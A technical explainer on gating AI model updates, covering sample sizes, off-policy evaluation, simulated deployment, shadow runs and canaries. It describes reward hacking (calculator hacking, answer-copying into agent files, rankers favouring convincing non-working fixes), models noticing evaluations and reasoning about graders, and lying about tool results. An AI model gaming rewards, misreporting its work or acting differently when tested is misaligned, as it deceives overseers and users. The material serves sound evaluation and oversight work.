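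A separate check rejects updates that copy failed questions and their answers into the agent's files or add too many worked examples. Without this check, accuracy on one benchmark's test set was 80.1% instead of 86.9%. The performance gate probably accepted some of these updates because copied answers raise the score on the questions they came from.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose a gate tests the candidate and the incumbent on 500 separate cases each, and both pass about 80%. The difference between their scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 2.5 points, so its 95% margin of error is about 5 points. A candidate that is truly 5 points better would show a significant gain only about half the time.

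The formula for training seeds also works here, with test cases in place of training runs. Schultzberg recommends it for planning experiments. At 95% confidence and 80% power, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 1,000 cases per model, a 3-point gain about 2,800, and a 2-point gain about 6,300.

Testing both models on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, because only the cases on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose that on 500 shared cases, the candidate passes 30 that the incumbent fails and fails 20 that the incumbent passes. The candidate leads by 2 points, but the margin of error is about 2.8 points instead of 5, so the gain is still not significant. With 34 wins and 16 losses, the lead would be 3.6 points and would be significant.

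With small batches, the decision can depend largely on luck. Suppose that in each batch of 40 questions, an agent has a 50% chance of getting each of 10 questions right and always gives the same answers to the other 30. If the *HarnessEvolve* performance gate compared this agent with an exact copy, using fresh answers from both, the copy would pass 33% of the time. The system corrects some of these errors later by choosing among the accepted versions on a separate validation set.

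For small slices, the result also depends on what the team means by "no worse". A lenient gate blocks a candidate only if its pass rate is significantly lower. A strict gate, like Spotify's, clears a candidate only if the data rule out a fall larger than an agreed margin. With 50 cases per model, a lenient gate at the 5% level misses a true fall from 90% to 80% about 59% of the time. If the true pass rate stays at 90%, a strict gate with a 5-point margin clears the candidate only about 21% of the time. The strict gate makes more sense for safety slices, but it needs enough cases to avoid blocking most candidates that haven't got worse.

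### Setting the thresholds

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, explains the thresholds for a marketing assistant built from several AI agents. In trial runs, the assistant completed about 92% to 95% of tasks and gave sources for 88% to 95% of the answers that needed them. Maiorano set both minimums at 80%. The limit on response time was 15 seconds, the point at which testers gave up waiting. The gate sends a build that misses any threshold to manual review, or rejects it outright if any score falls below 70% of its threshold.

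Wide margins like these prevent false blocks but can let real declines through. A build that completed 81% of tasks would pass even if the previous one had completed 95%, so a gate with a fixed floor also needs to compare each build with the one it would replace.

A gate with many criteria can also look more thorough than it is. Maiorano originally measured task success and helpfulness separately, but merged them because the same code detected failures for both and the two scores ranked all 38 runs identically.

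Verma recommends basing the limits for stability metrics on a team's own stable runs. Suppose a team sets its ceiling at the highest KL divergence among 20 healthy runs. If the next healthy run comes from the same process, it has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding the ceiling, whatever the distribution. With only 5 healthy runs, the chance is 1 in 6. This method controls false alarms but doesn't measure how many hacked candidates would stay below the ceiling.

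The threshold must be reachable by a good candidate. Bora once required the robot's foot to be in the air for 50% of its swing, but the reference movement the robot was copying achieved only about 30% at half size. A gate can also be too easy to pass. If it has never refused a candidate, its decisions don't show which candidates were good. Bora therefore recommends logging refusals and treating a gate as unvalidated until it has refused a candidate.

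Teams can test new standards on past decisions. Verma applied the seed formula to three earlier findings from the same project. One held up, another was stronger than first stated, and Verma withdrew the third, which was based on a single seed. A later chapter reinstates that claim after tests with four seeds.

### Why most blocks may be false alarms

Suppose 2% of candidates are hacked, and a gate blocks 90% of these but also 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 20 are hacked, and the gate blocks 18 of them. It also blocks 49 of the 980 sound candidates. Only 18 of its 67 blocks, or 27%, are correct.

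Catching all 20 hacked candidates would raise the share of blocks that are correct only from 27% to 29%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise it to 65%. The share also depends on how common hacking is. If 20% of candidates were hacked, 82% of the original gate's blocks would be correct.

A block for suspected hacking is therefore a reason to investigate, and 67 candidates are few enough to check a second time. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, 87% of the candidates that failed both would be hacked. However, the two checks together would catch only 81% of hacked candidates, and checks with the same weaknesses would do worse.

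A similar problem affects promotions. If most candidates are no better than the incumbent, a gate with ordinary statistical standards will promote a fair number of them. Schultzberg cites Berman and Van den Bulte's analysis of nearly 5,000 effects from experiments on the testing platform Optimizely. About 70% of the effects were truly zero, and 18% to 25% of the significant results were false, even in correctly run tests at the 5% level.

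### Testing the gate with hacked candidates

The 90% recall and 5% false-alarm rate in this example are assumptions. A team can measure the real figures by submitting candidates whose status it already knows:

1. Collect hacked candidates. These can be late checkpoints from runs where the reward rose while quality fell, models trained on purpose against a flawed verifier, or models fine-tuned to use a particular exploit.
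2. Confirm that each one is hacked, using evidence that the gate does not use, such as a human review of its outputs.
3. Add sound candidates with similar reward gains. Otherwise, a gate that blocked every large gain would look perfect.
4. Fix the thresholds and send all the candidates through the complete gate, without telling any human reviewers which are hacked.
5. For each type of hack, record the share that the gate blocked and which criterion blocked it. Record the share of sound candidates it blocked too.

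The incumbent makes a useful extra candidate. If the team submits it against itself many times, any reported improvement or decline is an error.

Testing a gate on a small number of hacked candidates gives only a rough estimate of its recall. If a gate blocks 18 of 20, its true recall could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. To be 95% confident that recall is above 90%, the gate would need to block 29 out of 29. Candidates trained with different seeds that share one exploit do not count as separate tests, because a gate that misses one will probably miss them all. The team should also measure recall on hacked candidates it did not use to set thresholds, or the estimate will be too high.

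Planted hacks may be easier to catch than those that arise naturally, because a developer who fine-tunes a model to cheat in a known way has already thought of the exploit and may have written a criterion for it. Checkpoints from real failures are therefore especially valuable, and a team should keep them when it abandons a run.

Maiorano's study includes something close to such a test. The gate rejected two of the 38 runs outright, and Maiorano recalculated its decisions with one criterion removed at a time. Without the criterion for sources, the gate would have promoted both builds. This shows how much the gate relied on that criterion, but it does not measure recall for hacking, because nobody had deliberately made the builds bad and the gate had classed them as failures using its own scores. Even if both had been independently confirmed as hacks, recall could still be as low as 22% after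 catching two out of two.

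## Estimating a candidate's behaviour from logged traffic

Hand-built tests and planted hacks cover only the situations their designers thought to include. A company with a deployed system also has logs of real user requests, and it can test a candidate on them before release. Off-policy evaluation reuses the rewards from the deployed system's past actions. Deployment simulation cuts old conversations short, has the candidate write the next reply, and grades that reply.

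### Reweighting logged rewards

Suppose a support assistant settles each complaint with either a refund or a replacement. The incumbent chooses a refund 80% of the time, while the candidate would choose each option half the time. The log contains ten complaints, each with a reward of 1 if the customer was satisfied and 0 if not.

| Action | Logged cases | Satisfied customers | Incumbent's probability | Candidate's probability | Weight |
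|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 8 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Replacement | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The incumbent's average reward is 0.6. The candidate would offer more replacements than the log contains, so the estimate gives each replacement more weight and each refund less. Each weight is the candidate's probability of choosing that action divided by the incumbent's, which is 0.625 for a refund and 2.5 for a replacement. The candidate's estimated reward is (4 × 0.625 + 2 × 2.5) / 10, or 0.75.

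In general, if the incumbent took action aᵢ in situation xᵢ with probability p and earned the reward rᵢ, and the candidate would take the same action with probability π, then the estimate is

V = (1/n) · Σ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / p(aᵢ|xᵢ)] · rᵢ

Statisticians call p the propensity and V the inverse-propensity estimate. V is right on average because an action appears in the log with probability p and its weight divides by p. These cancel, leaving each action's reward times the candidate's probability of taking it. To compute V, the team needs to have logged the incumbent's probabilities as well as its actions.

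A single case can change the result a lot. If one of the two customers who got a replacement had been unhappy, the candidate's estimate would have fallen from 0.75 to 0.5 and the incumbent's average from 0.6 to 0.5, leaving the candidate with no lead.

The problem grows when a system makes many decisions in a row, because the weights multiply. If the candidate is twice as likely as the incumbent to take each of 20 logged actions, the weight is about a million. A language model chooses every token, so even a ratio of 1.1 per token gives a weight of about 2.6 trillion after 300 tokens. The method therefore works better for systems that pick from a short list, such as a list of documents to retrieve, than for systems that write free text.

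### From an estimate to a lower bound

A gate that relied on the estimate alone would often promote a candidate whose estimate was high by chance. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, proposed a stricter rule. The team chooses a baseline, such as the incumbent's performance, and an error probability δ, such as 5%. The algorithm uses a fifth of the log to pick one candidate and the rest to test it. It returns the candidate only if a lower confidence bound on its performance reaches the baseline. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the incumbent stays.

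Splitting the log matters because testing two candidates on the same data, each with a 5% risk of error, can raise the risk of passing a bad one to as much as 10%. The guarantee covers only one test at a time. Over k rounds, each with an error risk of δ, the risk of at least one false pass can be as high as kδ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) gives this figure as a correction to the original 2δ.

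The same three researchers derived the bound in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). Let each Y be a weighted reward, capped at some value c. With probability at least 1 − δ, the candidate's true average reward is no lower than

Ȳ − √[2V·log(2/δ) / n] − 7c·log(2/δ) / [3(n − 1)]

where Ȳ is the average of the capped values and V is now their variance. Capping is safe because lowering the largest values can only lower the average. The team has to choose c on a separate part of the log.

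In the refund example, no weight exceeds 2.5, so c can be 2.5. With 500 complaints in the same proportions, the 95% lower bound is 0.595, just below the incumbent's 0.6, so the gate blocks the candidate. With 1,000 complaints, the bound is 0.65 and the candidate passes.

When weights are very uneven, the lower bound can be useless without the cap. Thomas and colleagues tested this on 100,000 runs of a simulated car climbing a hill, where the true average had to lie between 0 and 1. Their estimate was 0.191, and their lower bound was 0.154. A standard inequality without the cap gave a lower bound of −129,703.

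Certifying a small improvement still takes a lot of data. In a simulator trained on a large company's web traffic, a new rule for choosing adverts earned about 12% more clicks than the old one, but certifying that it was better took 2 million visitor histories. A bootstrap bound, which resamples the log thousands of times, needs far fewer histories, but it is approximate, so its error rate can exceed δ. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) later used bounds of this kind to decide automatically when to deploy a new model.

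### A gate built on the bound

*Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (Iscan, 2026) describes a gate of this type for a coding agent's memory of past bug fixes. When the agent meets an error, a ranker with fixed rules picks the stored fix that seems most relevant, or picks none. A second ranker, which learns from feedback, also scores the fixes but doesn't affect what the agent sees. The gate determines whether this learned ranker may take over a small share of low-risk cases.

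Feedback becomes a reward between −1 and 1. A verified fix gets 1, a fix the developer accepts gets 0.35, a rejected fix gets −0.60, and a false positive gets −1. The gate then runs its checks in a fixed order.

| Check | If the learned ranker fails it |
|---|---|
| Enough logged cases bear on its choices | Blocked |
| The false-positive rate is under a limit | Blocked |
| The 95% lower bound on its reward beats the incumbent's value by a set margin | Stays in the background |
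| Response times are acceptable, and the case is low-risk and does not concern reinforcement-learning code | Blocked |

A ranker that passes all four checks becomes eligible for a canary. Failing the third is less serious than failing the others, because it means there is too little evidence in the ranker's favour, and more can still be collected.

For the lower bound, Iscan uses a "doubly robust" estimate. It begins with a model's prediction q of the reward for whatever the candidate would choose, and then corrects that prediction by its weighted errors on the choices in the log:

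V = (1/n) · Σ { q(xᵢ, π) + [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / p(aᵢ|xᵢ)] · [rᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ)] }

When the predictions are good, the corrections are small and the estimate varies less. The corrections also cancel the errors of poor predictions on average, provided the propensities are right.

The gate has no track record yet. On a benchmark of 200 cases, the system made the expected decision 80% of the time with or without the learning components, because the learned ranker never controlled anything. Iscan lists deployment of the learned ranker among the claims the evidence does not support.

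### Actions the incumbent never took

Off-policy evaluation requires overlap, meaning that every action the candidate might take must have had some chance of appearing in the log. Iscan's incumbent always shows its top-ranked fix, so that fix has a propensity of 1 and every other fix has a propensity of 0. When the two rankers disagree, which are the cases that matter, the log contains no outcomes for the candidate's fix. The doubly robust estimate then relies on the reward model's predictions, and the log has no data to correct them. Counting the logged cases with a propensity above zero does not help, because every logged action has a propensity above zero.

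Thomas and colleagues proved that if no reward is negative, missing overlap can only make the inverse-propensity estimate too low, so a lower bound still holds. Iscan's rewards can be negative, so missing overlap can make the estimate too high. Suppose the candidate shows the incumbent's fix with probability 0.6, and that fix earns 0.5 on average. With probability 0.4 it shows a wrong fix that would earn −1. The candidate's true value is −0.1, but the inverse-propensity estimate is 0.3 because the wrong fixes never appear in the log.

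Rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1 removes this particular error. The incumbent's fix is then worth 0.75 and the wrong fix 0, so the candidate's estimate is 0.45, which is correct, and the gate blocks it. However, rescaling doesn't provide evidence about good fixes outside the log. Collecting that evidence requires the incumbent to show other options occasionally and record how likely it was to do so. If it shows an alternative 5% of the time, the log will contain some evidence about that alternative, but weights can reach 20 and users will see some worse suggestions.

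### Why a hacked reward passes

Even with perfect overlap and millions of records, the lower bound applies only to the logged reward. If Meta had logged hearts as the reward, the bound would have correctly shown the bubbly chatbot described earlier to be an improvement by that measure, whether or not its replies were more helpful.

The same could happen with Iscan's memory. A ranker could replace fixes that developers reject with convincing ones that they accept but that don't work. It would gain 0.95 per case unless somebody later reported the failure, and the gate's false-positive check depends on the same reports.

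*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) sets a more ambitious goal, a lower bound on performance under the demonstrator's true reward. The evaluator has to infer that reward because nobody can observe it, so the bound is only as reliable as the inference. A simpler precaution is to also run the ordinary estimator on a held-out measure from the same log, such as whether the customer had to complain again.

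### Replaying conversations with the candidate

A chatbot's log has no reward for the reply a candidate would write, because the incumbent almost certainly never wrote the same one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way round this, which is to generate the reply and grade it directly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give five steps:

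1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate write the next reply, in conditions as close to the live product as possible.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, old and new, and measure how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast, and they can inform the release decision.
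5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the rates with the forecast.

The fifth step comes too late to block the candidate, but it helps the team judge how far to trust the next forecast. Few of the gates discussed so far include such a check of their own reliability.

The method simulates only one reply, so it leaves out how users react to it. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, but users' reactions can still help find unlisted problems. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used AI judges to search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood had worsened. Those conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. In one, the assistant had written a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows, and the user discovered the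 error only after running it and losing data. An audit of single replies would have to spot that fault in the code.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from four "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer, ranging from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The graders tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the others concerned deception, such as inventing facts or lying about a tool's results.

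A gate's simplest task is to predict whether a problem will become more or less common. The real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, built from prompts that had made earlier models fail, predicted it correctly in 7 (54%). OpenAI warns that error rates on those prompts do not represent average traffic.

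The comparison covers only harmful content, since the older tests do not measure deception. Three of the older tests' six misses were cases where they found no extremist content from any model. They therefore could not predict a direction, which the scoring counted as wrong. Excluding those three cases makes the gap much narrower, with the simulation right in 9 of the remaining 10 and the older tests in 7. Across all changes in harmful content, large and small, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older tests in 16.

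Before examining the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered a harder test. They predicted that the simulation would beat a forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but it failed the test because its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The scoring rule gives the most weight to common behaviours, so a few categories largely determined the result. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

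| Category | Simulation's forecast | Forecast of no change | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between models, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation came closer than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most for a release decision, but a team can't use the simulation only for those, because nobody knows before release which rates will change.

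Some of the forecasts were made after the release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking, they corrected two errors in the comparison figures. The results supported the prediction that the simulation would estimate exact rates more accurately than the older tests (p = 0.047), but the team does not treat it as confirmed because of the late corrections.

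### Comparing simulated rates with simulated rates

The simulation has its own bias, which a gate can partly cancel by replaying the incumbent as well as the candidate. For harassment, the real rate rose from 56.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2, the incumbent, to 63.4 with GPT-5.4, the candidate. GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 36.5, which is 35% below GPT-5.2's real rate but only 3% below GPT-5.2's simulated rate of 37.6. The comparison between simulated rates is much closer to the real change, a 13% rise.

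Absolute limits need a margin for error. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but the worst were off by ten times that or more. A team that would tolerate 20 cases per 100,000 might therefore block a candidate at a forecast of 10, though that margin would still have been too small for the worst forecast error.

### Calculator hacking

That miss concerned a real case of reward hacking, which OpenAI named calculator hacking. Because of a bug in training, GPT-5.1 sometimes opened its web browser tool to do sums and then behaved as though it had searched for information. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) says the model had learned to use search superficially. The behaviour reached users when GPT-5.1 was released.

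Williams and colleagues later replayed GPT-5's conversations with GPT-5.1 and ran the automated audit on the replies. The audit would have exposed calculator hacking before release, even though GPT-5's own conversations had shown no sign of it. This is the most direct evidence that replayed traffic can reveal a hack nobody had thought to test for. But it is one success with a fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew what there was to find. Calculator hacking was also the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in that period's ChatGPT traffic, so they had no other case on which to test the audit.

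The method's largest error came after the behaviour was on the list, when it should have been easier to track. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A gate using the forecast would have recorded a sixfold improvement on GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, when the rate actually tripled.

To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. If changes in what users asked had caused the errors, this replay should have matched production. The largest errors remained, so the fault lay mostly in the simulated conditions. If those conditions had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main problem was generating replies with different software from the live product's, and has since fixed this. A hack that involves a tool may therefore not appear in a gate's simulation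 if the tool or the surrounding software behaves differently there.

### How many replies a rare behaviour needs

If a behaviour occurs in a share q of replies, the chance of seeing none in n replies is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a team needs

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − q), or roughly 3/q

At calculator hacking's real rate in GPT-5.4, that is about 8,500 replies.

| Cases per 100,000 replies | Replies for a 95% chance of seeing one | Expected cases in 200,000 replies |
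|---|---|---|
| 35.2 | 8,500 | 70 |
| 11.0 | 27,000 | 22 |
| 1.7 | 176,000 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 600,000 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 30 million | 0.02 |

A faithful simulation of 200,000 replies would have contained about 70 cases, but the forecast implied three or four. A shortage of data therefore does not explain the miss.

An audit may not recognise a new problem from a single example. When Williams and colleagues checked GPT-5.4's real traffic, they assumed that a behaviour had to appear at least ten times to be recognised. With 700,000 conversations, they could rule out new problems more common than about 3 in 100,000. Comparing two models takes still more data. To distinguish a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 from one of 11.0 per 100,000 with 95% confidence and 80% power, a gate needs about 62,000 replies from each model.

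OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, a team could use importance sampling, as EleutherAI did for rare exploits, and replay mostly the conversations that are most likely to go wrong. This still requires old conversations that can provoke the failure.

At such low rates, the grader's mistakes can outnumber the real cases. If it wrongly flags 1 good reply in 1,000, it adds about 100 false cases per 100,000 replies, nearly three times the number of real calculator hacks. Step five won't expose this error, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the production rate it is checked against, so the two can match even when both are wrong. For deception, the graders also read the model's written reasoning, so they may miss deception that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

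### Why replayed traffic looks less like a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and a gate would then measure behaviour that differs from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it whether each came from real use or an evaluation. A separate monitor checked the model's reasoning for "metagaming", meaning any thoughts about how it might be overseen or graded.

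| Source of the transcripts | Classified as an evaluation | Contained metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 29% |

Ordinary tests are recognisable by their format. The classifier's reasoning mentioned cues such as exam-style questions and instructions to produce a file called solution.py. Replayed conversations mostly lack these cues because they begin with untidy messages from real users. The few real conversations that the classifier labelled as tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

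The figure for reward-hacking tests is the most worrying for a promotion gate. If a model thinks about its graders in three quarters of the tests meant to catch hacking, but in about one in a thousand real conversations, its hacking rate in those tests is a poor predictor of its hacking rate in use.

These replays ran GPT-5.2 on its own past conversations, which is the easiest case. A gate would replay a candidate on the incumbent's conversations, where the earlier replies may not sound like the candidate's own. The comparison did not test whether a model notices this mismatch.

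### Simulating the tools as well

Agents pose a further problem because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and other systems. Recreating all of those systems as they were when the traffic was logged is often impossible. Running an untested candidate on the live systems could cause the damage that the gate is meant to prevent.

OpenAI uses another language model to simulate tool responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to an agent running GPT-5.4. They gave the simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. A judge was shown a real and a simulated version of the same task and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none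 of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

When the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks in this way, misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones. This result was better than the calculator-hacking forecast, but a replay that looks realistic to a judge can still give the wrong rate for a new candidate. OpenAI also estimated rates of harmful content on production-like traffic before releasing GPT-5.5.

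### Public chat data

Only the developer has a product's private logs. To test whether outsiders could use the same method, OpenAI's researchers replaced the logs with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. People had agreed to share these in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The researchers cut 100,000 of the conversations short and had newer models write the final reply.

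Forecasts from WildChat's public conversations were less accurate, with an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Williams and colleagues could still use them to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, and were right 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Sheahan and Carroll found that the public conversations also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the users had been talking to models released years earlier.

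Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools than for the rest. Calculator hacking is one of the six, so the method's success with it for GPT-5.1 was an exception. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting, so they offer few opportunities for failures that arise in long tasks. Outside evaluators also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

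## Shadow runs, canaries and live experiments

Replayed traffic is less informative when the copy of the product it runs in differs from the real one. OpenAI's simulated conditions made its forecast for calculator hacking 21 times too low. Live stages remove this problem by testing the candidate on current traffic in the real system, but they put users at risk, so teams expose users to the candidate gradually.

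### What each live stage adds

A shadow run adds current inputs, real timing and real load. A canary also sends the candidate's outputs to some users, who react to them. In a live experiment, or A/B test, software assigns each user at random to the candidate or the incumbent and keeps them on that version throughout. The groups then differ only by chance and by version, so the team can estimate how much the candidate changed users' behaviour.

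| Stage | Who receives the candidate's outputs | What the team can measure | What it can't measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Nobody | Errors, response time, cost, disagreement with the incumbent | Users' reactions and the effects of the candidate's actions |
| Canary | A small share of traffic | Failures and complaints in real use | Rare or slow effects |
| Live experiment | A random group of users, often for weeks | Differences in behaviour that the candidate caused | Effects that appear later or that no metric covers |

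One test can serve as both a canary and an experiment. Microsoft described starting with a small experiment on its search engine, Bing, and then showing the new version to about 10% of Bing's users (Bing, 2013).

The test itself can be faulty. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, recommend continuously running A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version. At the 95% confidence level, about 5% of these comparisons should show a significant difference. A much higher share, or a group much larger or smaller than planned, points to a problem with the assignment, the logging or the statistics.

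### Faults that isolated tests missed

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, studied upgrades to a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. Each skill was a separate software module. They prepared 42 new versions of these modules, 18 sound and 24 with planted faults. Some faulty versions required wider permissions, and others had lost their safe-abort routines. A few resembled hacked candidates in that they performed better in some cases but moved more aggressively or retried too often.

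A version that passed compatibility checks went into a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and then into a shadow run. In the shadow run, it received the same inputs as the active version, but only the active version moved the arm. The system recorded differences between the two versions' outputs, warnings and execution traces.

The sandbox detected an average of 24 policy problems, 18 stalls and 6 recovery faults per repetition of the experiment. It found no unstable retries, because they depended on timing that the sandbox did not reproduce. The shadow run found 8 unstable retries and 17 further policy problems, and accounted for 40% of all detections.

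That figure is a share of detections, so it does not mean that 40% of the faulty versions would have gone undetected. There were about 80 detections, 48 of them from the sandbox, and a single faulty version probably set off several. Removing the shadow run is a better test of its value. Without it, the share of faulty versions caught fell from 75.0% to 66.7%, and unsafe activations rose from zero to 6.2%. Task success barely changed, falling from 67.7% to 67.2%, so a gate based only on success would have shown little benefit from the shadow run.

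Qin and colleagues calculated from existing logs what effect removing the shadow run would have, though partial re-runs agreed to within two points. The "live" inputs were simulated. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a second kind of test can find faults the sandbox misses, but weaker evidence about real traffic.

Final task success was lower under the full process (67.4%) than when every new version went straight into service (72.9%), although the difference was not statistically significant. In the last round, the rate of unsafe activations was zero with the process and 60% without it.

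Shadow runs are also limited for agents that act over many steps, because once the candidate makes a different choice from the incumbent, later inputs still reflect what the incumbent did. For example, a shadow run can show that a candidate support assistant would have refused a refund, but not how the customer would have replied.

### How traffic returns to the incumbent

An automatic rollback needs rules that a program can check during the canary. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) sets out such rules for prediction models whose data drift, meaning the relation between inputs and correct answers changes over time. When a model's accuracy drops, the system trains a replacement on recent data and sends it to a two-stage canary.

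The candidate first handles 20% of incoming cases, until the correct answers to 300 of them are known. It then handles all cases until 600 more answers have arrived, while the incumbent makes predictions in the background for comparison. The incumbent takes back all the traffic if any of these things happens:

- The candidate's accuracy falls more than 3 percentage points below the incumbent's on the same cases.
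- The candidate does worse than a model that always predicts the most common answer.
- The inputs look corrupted for a sustained period, for example because a sensor's reading has frozen.
- The candidate gives one answer to everything, while the incumbent's answers still vary and mostly disagree with it.
- The correct answers don't arrive before a time limit.

The time limit prevents a broken data pipeline from promoting an unchecked model. Disagreement alone doesn't trigger a return, because a good candidate should disagree with an outdated incumbent on almost every case after a sudden change in the data.

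A candidate that sets off none of these rules must still show some evidence of improvement. The system counts the cases that only the candidate got right, n₁, and those that only the incumbent got right, n₀, and calculates

z = (n₁ − n₀) / √(n₁ + n₀)

The candidate replaces the incumbent if z is at least 1. It would pass with 41 wins and 31 losses (z = 1.18) but not with 40 wins and 32 losses (z = 0.94). This standard is lenient, since a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would pass about 16% of the time.

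Checking a canary repeatedly helps to stop a bad candidate early, but it also makes a rollback by chance more likely. If a team applies an ordinary test at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore treat their accuracy rule as a rough screen and don't claim a known error rate for it. A sequential test would have a known error rate because it accounts for repeated checks.

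Rollback can also fail. Qin and colleagues disturbed newly activated robot skills with sensor noise, delays and unfamiliar objects, and the system restored a safe working state in about 80% of attempts. They estimated that this would fall to 58% without a check before activation that recovery would still work with the new version. A software team can rehearse the rollback before the canary starts, but switching a support assistant back to the old model doesn't recover refunds the new one paid out by mistake.

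### When a canary does more harm than good

Sadeghian and colleagues measured the canary's effect by comparing two systems that both retrained whenever a drift detector raised an alarm. One deployed each new model immediately, and the other sent it through the canary first. They used 13 data streams, eight real and five with artificial changes added to real data. Adding the canary lowered net utility on 11 streams and raised it on one. On the remaining stream, neither system retrained.

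Net utility is the number of correct predictions minus penalties for the system's actions. In the main comparison, the penalty for a retrain equaled the loss from one wrong prediction, and the penalty for a rollback was a fifth of that. The table shows six of the real streams.

| Stream | Net utility without the canary | Change with the canary | Rollbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 401,208 | −18,595 | 57.1 |
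| Insect sensors, recurring changes | 219,997 | −29,635 | 10.3 |
| Flight delays | 330,968 | −9,530 | 13.7 |
| Electricity prices | 32,538 | −246 | 6.8 |
| Weather | 12,446 | +59 | 1.5 |
| Poker hands | 513,697 | 0 | 0 |

At those prices, 57 rollbacks cost less than 12 wrong predictions, so the losses came almost entirely from lower accuracy. The canary rejected many retrained models that would have helped, while the outdated model kept making mistakes.

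Chance explains some of these rejections. Suppose a candidate is 2 points more accurate than the incumbent, and exactly one of the two is right in 20% of cases. Over 600 cases, the candidate would fail to reach a z of 1 about 46% of the time. The cases in a short canary can also differ from later ones. Sadeghian and colleagues tried routing cases in a way that made the accuracy estimates 2.3 times less variable, but it did not improve the results on the electricity data. They suggest that even a precise estimate from 300 cases may be a poor predictor of accuracy on the next 10,000.

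The results also depend on the assumed penalty for retraining. When a retrain counts as only one wrong prediction, a system can accept almost every new model with little effect on its score. The team's full system, which combined the canary with stricter rules about when to retrain, beat constant retraining, alarm-triggered retraining and no retraining on only four streams. It did so only when each retrain counted as at least 41 to 237 wrong predictions, depending on the stream. Even on a stream with corrupted data, built to test the value of rollback, it finished 25,819 points behind the system that deployed every new model immediately.

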